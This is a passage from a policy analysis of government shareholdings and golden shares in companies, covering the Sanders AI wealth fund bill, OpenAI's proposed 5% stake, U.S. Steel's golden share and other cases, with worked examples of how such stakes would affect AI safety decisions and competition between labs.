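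Commerce has since extended the approach to smaller technology companies. In a single week it announced nine deals with makers of quantum computers, which use quantum physics to attempt calculations beyond ordinary computers. Roytburg describes these deals as closer to outlines than to signed contracts. The government also holds a stake in xLight, an unlisted start-up that is developing lasers for chipmaking and files no public accounts. There is no official list of the government's shares. Federal budget rules also record a purchase as spending but have little means of recording a gain, so no budget document showed the rise in the value of the government's Intel stake from $8.9 billion to $42 billion by July 2026. The stake's influence on officials must therefore come mostly from news coverage.

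Private financial interests complicate this case, as they did Nvidia's export licences. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to ethics filings cited by Roytburg. The White House says his children manage his assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

### The 5% proposal

OpenAI's proposal grew out of its April 2026 policy paper, which called for a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". By early June the White House was also discussing a stake, but the two sides had not settled any details, according to *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026).

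The Financial Times reported a more definite plan on July 2. Each leading American lab would put 5% of its shares into a single government fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether other developers supported the idea. Under another version, the government would place the shares in the investment accounts it has created for children. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* explains that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the government took the Intel shares under the CHIPS Act and has no such law for AI labs.

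By early December 2026, no lab had handed over any shares. In the autumn, Trump neither ruled out the idea nor committed to it. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares the Sanders bill with OpenAI's plan. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first, but Sanders could introduce it again.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders's bill would take ten times as much as OpenAI offered. The U.S. Senate text covers any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust every year. The bill would cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as AI developers. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the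 tax would then apply only to that part.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would choose members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among the AI companies the bill covers, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so the commission could cite them to justify either delaying a model or protecting its sales.

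The commission would also appoint as many directors as its shares allow. The bill would let these directors pursue the five goals even where that conflicted with their usual duty to shareholders, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. This answers one objection to using public shareholding as a safety tool, which is that a director who votes to delay a profitable model might have to defend the vote in court.

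With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need support from at least one other shareholder or director to pass one. Chief executives usually decide when to launch a product, and a tied board cannot overrule them. The commission would therefore need one ally to adopt a rule requiring board approval for every major launch. Its directors could then stop a launch by voting no. The founders could not outvote the commission with special shares that carry extra votes, because the company would have to give the Treasury half of every class of share.

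### Dilution with 100 shares

The companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, so existing owners would not have to hand any over. Suppose a company has 100 shares and is worth $100 billion, and its founder owns 20 of the shares. If the company issued 50 new shares to the Treasury, the Treasury would own 50 of 150, or a third. To give the Treasury half, the company would have to issue 100. It would receive nothing for them, so it would still be worth $100 billion, but each share would be worth $500 million instead of $1 billion. The founder would still have 20 shares, but they would be 10% of the company and worth $10 billion, down from $20 billion.

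The company would also owe the Treasury one new share for each share it issued later, whether to investors or to its own staff.

| Stage | Existing owners | New investor | Treasury | Treasury's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 shares | None | None | 0% |
| After the tax | 100 shares | None | 100 shares | 50% |
| After selling 10 shares | 100 shares | 10 shares | 110 shares | 50% |

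This second rule would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose that after the tax the company sells new shares for $10 billion in cash. It is now worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury owns $55 billion. The new investor's shares must be worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the existing owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before the sale. They break even only if the company uses the cash to build something worth $20 billion. If the company instead spends $10 billion of its own profits, the Treasury bears half the cost and receives half the value, so the existing owners lose nothing on a project that is worth what it cost.

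The rule would therefore favour companies that can pay for data centres from profits or loans over loss-making developers that rely on selling shares. A newcomer would not face the tax until its AI sales passed $200 million, which is when it would most need investors. The rule would also slow data centre construction across the industry. Sanders might not mind, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but it would slow the incumbents' rivals most.

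### Where the cash would come from

Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth about $7 trillion at June 2026 prices, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, or $350 billion, enough to pay every American more than $1,000. But the fund would hold shares, not cash, and the bill bars any payout that would require selling them.

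Dividends could not cover the $350 billion payout at current share prices. The Treasury would own half of each company, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion for it to receive that much. Companies worth $14 trillion earn about $560 billion a year if investors value them at 25 times earnings. Even if they distributed all of that and kept nothing for new data centres, the Treasury would get $280 billion. Many of the developers have little or no profit to distribute.

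That leaves four other options. The commission could sell shares, since the bill forbids only a payout that requires a sale, but each sale would reduce its votes. Congress could borrow the money or raise other taxes, but then the fund would not be paying for the cheques. The payments could be smaller than Sanders has suggested. Finally, a commission under pressure to produce cash could use its votes to demand higher dividends, which would leave the companies less money for safety testing as well as for new computers.

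Sanders argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would pay nothing for its shares, so it would have no purchase money to lose. But its half of the shares would lose value along with everyone else's, and a 10% fall in share prices would cut each person's yearly payment by about $100. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still pay for a rescue from ordinary revenue, as it did in 2008, and it would have more reason to do so if a bankruptcy would wipe out part of the public's fund.

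### Owning a lab and delaying its models

The argument that ownership would weaken safety rules is clearest for a stake as large as Sanders proposes. The testing rule in the earlier example cost a developer $4 billion of profit a year by delaying its models. A state with half the shares would lose $1.58 billion a year, and its stake would fall in value by $39.5 billion at 25 times earnings. The commission's members could not ignore that loss, because it would reduce payments to the public.

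OpenAI's talks with the administration in the summer of 2026 raised this conflict in practice. The White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and had asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios noted that a stake would have given the government a vested interest in that decision. If a month's restriction had reduced OpenAI's value by 1% from the $852 billion valuation in its March fundraising, a 5% stake would have lost $426 million and a 50% stake $4.3 billion.

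OpenAI's shares had no daily price that would have shown the loss, but both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. A government that planned to sell shares at the listing would have a particular reason not to delay a model's release in the months before it.

An investor in both companies told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. OpenAI was waiting for permission from the people to whom it made the offer, a situation close to the bargaining over Nvidia's export licences. Anthropic's experience suggests that relief did not depend on shares. The government had held up its Claude models with export controls and lifted them after intense negotiations, and NBC Palm Springs mentions no offer of stock. The week OpenAI's offer became public, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI, which could take some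 of these decisions away from a government that owned shares.

The information and votes that come with a board seat would be most useful to the government before a model goes on sale. The White House reviewed finished models, but a developer's staff may use a model for months before then, and a model that can write code can cause harm inside the company during that time. A director could vote against using it internally. The government would need no new law for this, which matters because its power over releases rests partly on requests and on export rules written for other purposes.

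OpenAI's plan would have brought the conflict of interest without this benefit, unless the shares came with board seats. Intel regularly briefs the Commerce Department, which suggests that officials might learn a good deal without board seats, but the White House could already demand information from OpenAI as a condition of approving a launch. The case for shares as a safety tool is therefore strongest when a government holds a large stake with board seats and has no power to block a release. If a regulator can already block releases, a stake mainly gives it a financial reason to allow them.

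### A share of every leading lab

Both OpenAI and Sanders would spread the state's holdings across the industry. This could reduce the pressure on each lab to release models before its rivals do. Suppose labs A and B can each test a new model for three more months or rush it out. The table shows each lab's profit in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10 and 10 | 6 and 13 |
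| A rushes | 13 and 6 | 9 and 9 |

Lab A earns $3 billion more by rushing, whatever lab B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore rush and earn $9 billion each, although each would earn more if both tested. A lab that rushes gains $3 billion but costs the other $4 billion, so an owner who received all the profits of both labs would make them test.

How much a partial owner changes the outcome depends on the size of the stake. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a formula for the weight that a company's managers would give to a rival's profit if they acted for their shareholders in proportion to their votes. Suppose the state owns a fraction s of each lab, each lab's founder owns a fraction o of that lab alone, and everyone else's holdings are too small to matter. The formula then becomes

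weight on the rival's profit = s² / (s² + o²)

In this example, rushing gains a lab $3 billion and costs its rival $4 billion, so the lab will test if the weight it gives its rival's profit is above 0.75. If each founder had 20% before the state took its shares, a 5% state holding leaves the founder with 19%, and the weight is about 0.06. With the 50% holding in the Sanders bill, the founder has 10% and the weight is 0.96. A 5% stake in every lab would therefore do almost nothing to stop the race, and it would do nothing if the state had to vote with each board, as it does at Intel. A 50% stake could end the race between labs that the state partly owned, but foreign labs would still have an incentive to rush.

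But the Sanders bill might prevent the commission from using this power. It would forbid the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has the effect of doing so. Release timing is one of the main ways labs compete, so if the commission's directors at two labs voted for the same three-month delay, a rival shareholder could argue that they had broken the law. The clause is meant to stop a public owner from raising prices across an industry, but as written it could also stop the owner from ending a race between labs.

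The worry about prices comes from research on common ownership, where the same investors own shares in competing companies. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) studied US airlines, whose largest shareholders include the same few investment firms. They compared ticket prices on the same routes over time and found that fares rose as the overlap in ownership increased, and were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Airlines with high fares might simply attract certain investors, so the researchers also studied a 2009 merger between two big investment firms, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with the airline business. Fares rose more on the routes where the merger increased the overlap most.

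Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The measure in the earlier study combines who owns each airline with how much of each route the airline serves. When they separated the two, they found that the link with fares came from market shares, not ownership. Market shares can move with fares for many reasons unrelated to ownership, such as a change in demand. Researchers also disagree about how to count shareholders of bankrupt airlines, who no longer control them. A common objection is that nobody has shown how a fund with a few per cent of several airlines would get their managers to charge more.

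The critics probably have the stronger argument about airlines, because the whole result depends on the measure they dispute. Their objection is less reassuring when a state owns AI labs. An investment fund can influence competition only through managers, while a government writes the rules of the market, so it can raise the cost of entry with a licence or keep a foreign model out without speaking to any director.

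Evidence on entry is closer to this case. *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol, 2018) found that after patents on American medicines expired, generic drug makers were less likely to enter a market when they shared more of their shareholders with the company that sold the original. But investors in that study partly owned both companies, whereas the state would own no part of a new AI lab below the $200 million threshold. The state would therefore share in the incumbents' losses and receive nothing from the newcomer except tax. The commission's goal of fair competition would do little for the newcomer, because it applies only among companies large enough to fall under the bill.

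### Reassuring investors

Some investors might still want the government as a shareholder because, as Perotti's *Credible Privatization* explains, a government that keeps shares in a company it privatises would bear part of the loss if it later interfered. Keeping shares also benefits a government that leaves the company alone, because it can sell them at a better price once buyers trust it.

Investors in AI companies also have reason to fear interference, since voters might turn against the companies if they destroyed many jobs. Suppose a future government considered a price cap that moved $10 billion from a lab's shareholders to its customers. With a 5% stake, the government would lose $0.5 billion on its own shares, which would hardly stop it. With a 50% stake, it would lose $5 billion. Yet the Sanders bill could not reassure investors, because a government that had taken half of their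 companies once could do so again. Perotti's argument is about a government that keeps part of a company it already owns and gives up control, whereas the bill would have the government take half of companies it does not own, along with votes.

A government stake large enough to reassure investors would also weaken the government's incentive to regulate for safety. A government that owned half of a lab would lose $5 billion from any decision that cost the lab $10 billion, whether it capped the lab's prices or delayed a dangerous model. The stake would discourage both decisions equally, although only the price cap would break a promise to investors.

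## Golden shares: a veto without income

If a state owned half of an AI lab, a rule that delayed the lab's models would cost the state billions of dollars. A golden share gives the state a say in the company's decisions without that cost. Governments that hold one therefore show how a state uses power over a company when it has almost no money at stake.

The British government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, mainly to stop foreign buyers from taking control. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) note in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* that Britain still has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in its rival Thales.

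### How a charter creates the veto

A company's charter sets out its classes of shares and the rights of each class. To create a golden share, the owners add a new class to the charter, often with a single share in it, and issue that share to the state. The charter lists the decisions that the company may not take without the holder's written consent. The list has to include changes to the charter, or the other shareholders could vote to remove the veto.

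A state could put the same restrictions in an ordinary contract, but a company that breaks a contract usually only pays damages. A charter can make the forbidden act void. U.S. Steel's charter, quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, voids any listed decision taken without consent.

A golden share itself gives the state almost no financial stake in the company. Friedman and colleagues report that the U.S. Steel share pays no dividends and that the government cannot transfer it. Brazil has 12 golden shares in the mining company Vale. At the price in Vale's *Shareholding Structure* (2025), 12 ordinary shares were worth about $130, while the whole company was worth about $46 billion. The state still loses tax if a veto reduces the company's profit, but the golden share adds nothing to that loss.

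A golden share that pays no income also gives its holder little reason to consider what a veto costs the company. Suppose a company wants to close a plant that loses $100 million a year, and the government refuses. With a golden share and a 21% profit tax, the state bears $21 million of the yearly loss. If it also owned 61% of the shares, as the US Treasury did at General Motors, it would bear about $69 million. Keeping the plant open is therefore cheaper for a government with only a golden share, and private shareholders bear more of the loss.

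A veto can also be worth a lot in bargaining. The owner of that plant would give up almost $100 million a year for permission to close it, perhaps by building a factory in a place the government prefers. None of this would appear as income in the state's accounts.

### U.S. Steel's ten vetoes

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the sale in January 2025 on national security grounds, and Trump had also promised to stop it. In June 2025 Trump allowed it on condition that Nippon Steel invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel and give the government a golden share. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law Review, calls this the first golden share the US government has held.

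The June 2025 charter lists ten kinds of decision that need consent, including any change to the charter itself. The table shows the others.

| What U.S. Steel may not do without consent | Until | Who gains most from the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant, except temporarily | June 2027 | Workers there |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site, except temporarily | June 2035 | Workers there |
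| Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 | Employees |
| Reduce or delay the promised investment | No end date | Steel towns and builders |
| Sell steel for less than 85% of a market price index, on average over six months | No end date | Rival steelmakers |
| Ignore the government's advice on trade complaints | No end date | American steelmakers |
| Make a major purchase of an American competitor | No end date | Steel buyers |
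| Change its name, leave Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | No end date | Pittsburgh, and politicians who promised an American company |
| Take direct aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date | Rival steelmakers |
| Change where it gets its materials, unless the change benefits the company or its customers | No end date | American suppliers |

The price rule shows how a golden share can protect incumbents. If the index averages $900 a ton, U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to sell at an average price below $765. Competitors such as Cleveland-Cliffs are safer from a price war with U.S. Steel, which has a rich Japanese parent, but carmakers and builders lose the chance of cheaper steel.

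Although the rule on trade complaints is worded as a veto, it lets the government order U.S. Steel to act, because the company may not "fail to follow" the government's recommendation. The investment rule similarly makes the company's promised spending mandatory, because it needs permission to spend less.

Nothing on the list concerns plant safety. On August 11, 2025, an explosion at U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers, and the ordinary safety agencies were responsible for investigating it. In November Trump gave coke plants a two-year exemption from a 2024 limit on toxic air pollution. The exemption also covered U.S. Steel's competitors, so the golden share does not explain it, but holding the share did not make the government stricter either.

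### The Granite City plant

In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, and concentrate the work at its plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Granite City had made no steel of its own since 2023. The company said it would not lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned U.S. Steel that Trump would use the golden share. According to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), the company reversed its decision on September 19 and said it had found a way to keep supplying the plant, but did not describe it. *Tools of Statecraft* counts this as a use of the veto, while the White House said it had intervened with "the threat" of one. The Wall Street Journal first reported the intervention, according to Paoli's *Trump is already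 wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (2025).

The threat may have gone beyond what the charter covers. The charter forbids the company to close, idle or sell the plant, and a plant that keeps its whole staff but processes no slabs might not count as idle. No court has decided the question because the company gave in. Companies that need a government's goodwill on tariffs or contracts will often give in, so the exact wording of a veto limits the government less than it appears to.

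The veto protected jobs but had little to do with national security. The slabs would have gone to other American plants, so the country would have lost little or no steel production. The protection for Granite City also lasts only until June 2027.

The plant has done better than the company expected. U. S. Steel restarted one of the plant's two blast furnaces in March and hired about 400 people, citing customer demand (U. S. Steel, 2026). A 50% tariff on most imported steel, in force since June 2025, probably raised that demand. The golden share may have contributed by keeping the plant running until the furnace restarted.

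The company's workers still had to bargain for protections the list left out. The United Steelworkers had opposed the sale partly because it feared that Nippon Steel would move work to non-union American plants, which the charter does not forbid. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) quotes law professor Alvin Velazquez, who called the share significant leverage in the hands of a consistently pro-union president but otherwise "a wild card". In November 2026 the union won a promise of $4.5 billion for plants it represents, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026).

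### A veto for a named person

US Steel's June 2025 charter requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump" or someone he designates for as long as he is president. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belongs to whoever is president, but the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump.

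In November, Trump (2025) wrote in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". He gave the share's vetoes to William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce official responsible for international trade. The share also lets him appoint one director, and he chose David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer who had told Intel that its deal was not a negotiation. Both appointments last only while the two men work for the government, and Trump can end them sooner, so neither is likely to refuse him.

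Courts would probably not interfere with the share. It came out of the government's review of foreign takeovers, and the law on those reviews bars judges from questioning the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. The same law lets the government impose conditions to resolve that threat. *Tools of Statecraft* concludes that the share is legally sound, partly because its terms do not appear to violate the company's constitutional rights.

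The holder of a golden share can also be blamed when a plant closes. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share put Trump in a difficult position, because a president who can save one plant has to explain why another closed.

### Vale and the Brumadinho dam

Brazil kept golden shares in Vale when it sold control of the company in 1997. The shares let the government veto Vale's liquidation and any change to its name, headquarters or mining business. The government can also stop Vale from selling or shutting down parts of the mines, railways and ports that make up its iron-ore system. These powers protect national control of a major exporter.

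On January 25, 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Vale's mine near Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Another dam collapsed in November 2015 at a mine that Vale owned jointly with the Australian company BHP, killing 19. Vice-President Hamilton Mourão, then acting president, said a crisis committee was examining whether the government could remove Vale's managers. The president's chief of staff ruled out intervention the next day.

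The golden shares would have been of little use because they gave the government no power to dismiss executives or inspect dams. Vale's chief executive stepped aside in March after prosecutors and police recommended it. The national mining agency banned the type of dam that had failed, in which the operator raises the wall on top of the waste.

One of the vetoes could even have worked against safety. Days after the disaster, Vale announced that it would take ten such dams out of use and stop production nearby, which would cut its output by about a tenth. A government worried about exports might have argued that its golden shares let it object to closing those mines. Brazil's government did not, but a veto over closures does not help a state make a company close an unsafe operation.

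The government's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer gives it a different set of vetoes, covering a change of control, military programmes and the training of outsiders in military technology. In January 2019, two weeks before the dam collapse, the government decided not to veto a plan for Boeing to take over Embraer's passenger-jet business.

### Portugal's veto of the Vivo sale

Portugal Telecom and the Spanish company Telefónica jointly controlled Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. In June 2010 Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's half. At a meeting on June 30, about 74% of the votes cast by Portugal Telecom's shareholders were in favour. The Portuguese government then blocked the sale with its 500 special shares, which gave it a veto over the company's major decisions on investments and disposals. Prime Minister José Sócrates said that Brazil was strategically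 important to the company and the country.

The veto protected national prestige and the size of the incumbent phone company. Phone users in Portugal had nothing to gain from it, since Vivo's customers and network were in Brazil. The government could easily refuse the money because almost none of it would have gone to the state.

Eight days later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the special shares broke EU law. The European Commission had brought the case in 2008, before the Vivo veto, so the ruling concerned the shares themselves. The court found that they discouraged investors from other EU countries and so restricted the free movement of capital. Portugal argued that it needed the shares to keep the phone network working in a war or other emergency. The court accepted that public security can justify such powers, but found that Portugal had not explained how these shares would protect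 it and that the company's rules did not specify when the government could use them.

On July 28 Telefónica raised its offer to €7.5 billion, and the government let the sale go ahead. The veto had earned Portugal Telecom's shareholders another €350 million. The company agreed to spend roughly half of the €7.5 billion on a stake in Oi, another Brazilian operator, to keep a presence in the country. But by the time Oi sought protection from its creditors in 2016, its merger with Portugal Telecom had wiped out most of the value of what those shareholders still owned. Portugal gave up the special shares in 2011 as a condition of its international bailout.

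In 2002 the same court had struck down a French rule that required a minister's approval before any investor could acquire more than a set fraction of the oil company Elf Aquitaine, with the national interest as the only test. But it upheld Belgium's special shares in two gas companies, which let a minister oppose certain decisions about pipelines and other strategic assets. The minister had to act within strict deadlines, show a threat to the energy supply and give reasons that a court could review.

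### China's 1% shares

Chinese internet companies usually put the licences to run their websites and apps in a subsidiary based in China. Since about 2020, state-backed funds have bought 1% stakes in several of these subsidiaries. Officials call these stakes special management shares.

Weibo, a social network similar to X, has told its American investors that a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, the agency that censors China's internet, paid 10.7 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in April 2020 for 1% of its main operating subsidiary. The fund may appoint one of three directors and veto some decisions about content and fundraising. In April 2021 a similar fund took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and a Cyberspace Administration official joined its board. According to Techdirt,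 TikTok suggests that the arrangement applies only to the Douyin business. Shortly before Trump took a golden share in U.S. Steel, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to remove companies with a "Chinese golden share" from American stock exchanges.

These shares help the ruling party control what people read and watch. One percent of a subsidiary's profit is too small to matter to the Chinese state, which already had the power to fine the companies or remove their apps. Having a director on the board also lets the state learn about a new product or moderation policy before users see it.

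China does not rely on these shares to control AI models. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, whether or not the state owns a share in them.

### Effects on market value

In theory, a company should be less valuable if the state can block its profitable decisions. Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio tested this in *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2009), using data on 141 privatised companies in OECD countries from 1996 to 2000. They treated a company as government-controlled if the state was its largest shareholder or held special powers such as a golden share.

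By that definition, governments still controlled 62.4% of the companies at the end of 2000. Britain and other countries with a common-law tradition mostly used golden shares, while governments in continental Europe kept large blocks of ordinary shares. The privatised companies had caught up with similar private companies in market value relative to the book value of their assets. Bortolotti and Faccio did not find that continued government control had held their value down.

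The result is weak evidence that golden shares are harmless. Many of the companies in the sample had ordinary state shareholdings, and governments chose which companies to keep under control. Government protection can also raise a company's market value. A phone company that its government shields from foreign takeovers and new competitors may be worth more to shareholders while its customers pay higher prices. Investors might also ignore a veto they do not expect the government to use, and the sample ends long before Portugal used its veto.

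### What a golden share in an AI lab could cover

A golden share in an AI lab could be a safety tool only if its veto covered the decisions that create danger. The table lists four possible vetoes.

| Decision needing consent | Possible trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a powerful model | A test shows that the model can, for example, break into a secure network without help | The lab may run the test, and its own staff may use the model for months before release |
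| Starting a large training run | The plan calls for more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁶ | Developers can make a model more capable afterwards with much less computing power |
| A change of control | A buyer would pass a set fraction of the votes | The veto also protects the current managers from a takeover |
| Moving model weights abroad | Anyone copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a foreign data centre | The copy takes minutes and nobody can reliably undo it |

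The first two would affect safety most directly. Existing golden shares commonly include a veto over a change of control, which mostly affects who owns a company rather than how carefully it works.

A court can void a merger or factory sale that violates a veto and hand the property back, but it can't retrieve a model that is already on the internet. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. A veto over releases or transfers would therefore need advance notice, government access to the lab's test results and heavy penalties for executives who ignored it.

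The state could also use the wording of the U.S. Steel charter to make a lab act. If a lab's charter barred it from cutting safety research spending below a set level without consent, the government could hold it to that level. If the charter barred the lab from disregarding a testing body's recommendations, that body could require new safeguards before a launch. But a charter can just as easily give the government power to keep a lab running. If it applied U.S. Steel's rule against idling a production site to data centres, a lab would need the government's permission to suspend training after a failed safety test.

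The US government would also need a way to get the share. It got its share in U.S. Steel because a foreign buyer needed its approval, but an American lab needs no such approval unless a foreign takeover is pending. The government could instead demand a share in return for a contract or an export licence, or Congress could require one by law. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) discusses a more drastic route, the power to seize private property. The Constitution requires just compensation but does not otherwise limit what the government can take, and company shares are property.

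A compulsory veto might still be expensive. Porcaro puts the target valuation for Anthropic's stock market listing at $1.4 trillion. If a veto over the company's releases lowered that value by only 1%, shareholders could claim $14 billion.

### A veto compared with a licence

A golden share binds only one company, whereas a licensing law would require every developer to get permission before releasing a powerful model. If the government held a golden share in each of the three largest labs, a fourth lab could still release an equally dangerous model without the government's permission. Foreign developers would also be free to sell their models in the country, unless another law stopped them. But a golden share can cover decisions that a product licence usually doesn't, such as whether to use a new model inside the lab.

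Licences and golden shares also affect competition differently. A licence with a high fixed cost favours incumbents, while a golden share burdens only the company that issued it. If a veto delays an incumbent's model by three months, an entrant has three months to win its customers. The incumbent would then have reason to ask for something in return, such as a ban on foreign models, and the official responsible for the delay might be sympathetic.

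An agency that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary refusal, but a shareholder can vote no without giving a reason. *Tools of Statecraft* considers flexibility an advantage of golden shares. The usual agreements after a foreign takeover set fixed limits on what a company can do, while a golden share lets the company argue for a particular decision, so the rules can adapt as circumstances change. The article adds that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution, because some deals are too risky for a government role in the company's decisions to fix, and others carry so little risk that such a role would only deter investors.

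Flexibility is useful in AI because a fixed threshold can be out of date within months, but it also allows the kind of bargaining that decided the charge on Nvidia's exports. A lab facing a veto could offer to build a data centre in a particular state in exchange for approval of a launch, and the public might never find out. Belgium's gas shares suggest a compromise in which the holder would have 30 days to object, would have to publish the test results behind a refusal, and could refuse only because of a danger listed in the charter. These limits would make the veto very similar to a licence for a single company.

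### A president or a safety body

Who holds a golden share matters more when the holder has more discretion. A safety body would be blamed for a disaster and get little credit for a successful product, so it would tend to refuse too often. A president gains from new jobs and a national lead in AI before the next election, while the harm from a rushed release might come years later or in another country.

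The uses of golden shares so far support the same conclusion. The US government used its share to keep a plant working, and Portugal's government used its special shares to keep a foreign business. Neither government is known to have used a golden share to stop a company from doing something physically dangerous. This evidence is limited because none of the lists was written with such dangers in mind, but elected politicians chose what to put on them.

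A president could also use the veto against a lab for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that needs written consent for each major release has to think carefully before criticising the person who gives that consent or refusing a government contract. With the U.S. Steel wording, the veto would pass to a new holder on inauguration day. A lab might start a long training run under one holder and need another's permission to release the model, without knowing at the start what the new holder would want.

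### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic already has a private arrangement that gives power without income. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose directors but gives it no financial interest in the company. The trust is designed to have five trustees, who also have no financial stake. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three.

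The trust's power is broader than a golden share's but less direct. A board majority can order more testing, change the budget or dismiss the chief executive, whereas a golden share covers only the listed decisions. But the trustees cannot veto a particular release. They would have to persuade or replace their directors, perhaps after the model was already on sale. Stokel-Walker found no clear rule in Anthropic's prospectus on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

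Although the trustees don't depend on investors' money, it also matters who chooses them. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make the trustees less willing to oppose the founders. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A state golden share is the same gamble on the president's character, except that voters choose the president.

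The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has a more explicit veto, but it also has a large financial interest. It appoints all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company and owns 26% of the company. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the foundation's stake was worth about $221 billion, so a halt that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2.2 billion. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, thinks it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, which removes one of the conflicts.

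A private veto can also fail because its holders cannot withstand the reaction. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had caused the dismissal. A government would be much harder to push out than four directors, but staff could still threaten to move to a lab where the government had no golden share.

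## Who holds the claim: separate agencies, diversified funds and citizens' dividends

A president and a safety body would use the same golden share differently, and the effect of a claim that brings in money also depends on who holds it. Suppose a state collects $5 billion a year from AI companies. It could leave the money with the department that licenses their models, invest it in companies around the world, or send it to citizens as cheques. A safety rule that reduced this revenue would cost the state the same amount in all three cases, but who felt the loss, and when, would differ.

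### Norway's oil agencies

Norway is a hard test of separation because few states lose more when a safety rule costs an oil company money. Oil companies there pay the ordinary 22% company tax and then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, so the state takes 78% of each extra krone of profit (22% + 71.8% × 78%), according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*. The state also owns direct shares of oil and gas fields, equal to about 30% of the country's reserves, according to Petoro, the state company that manages them. It owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil company.

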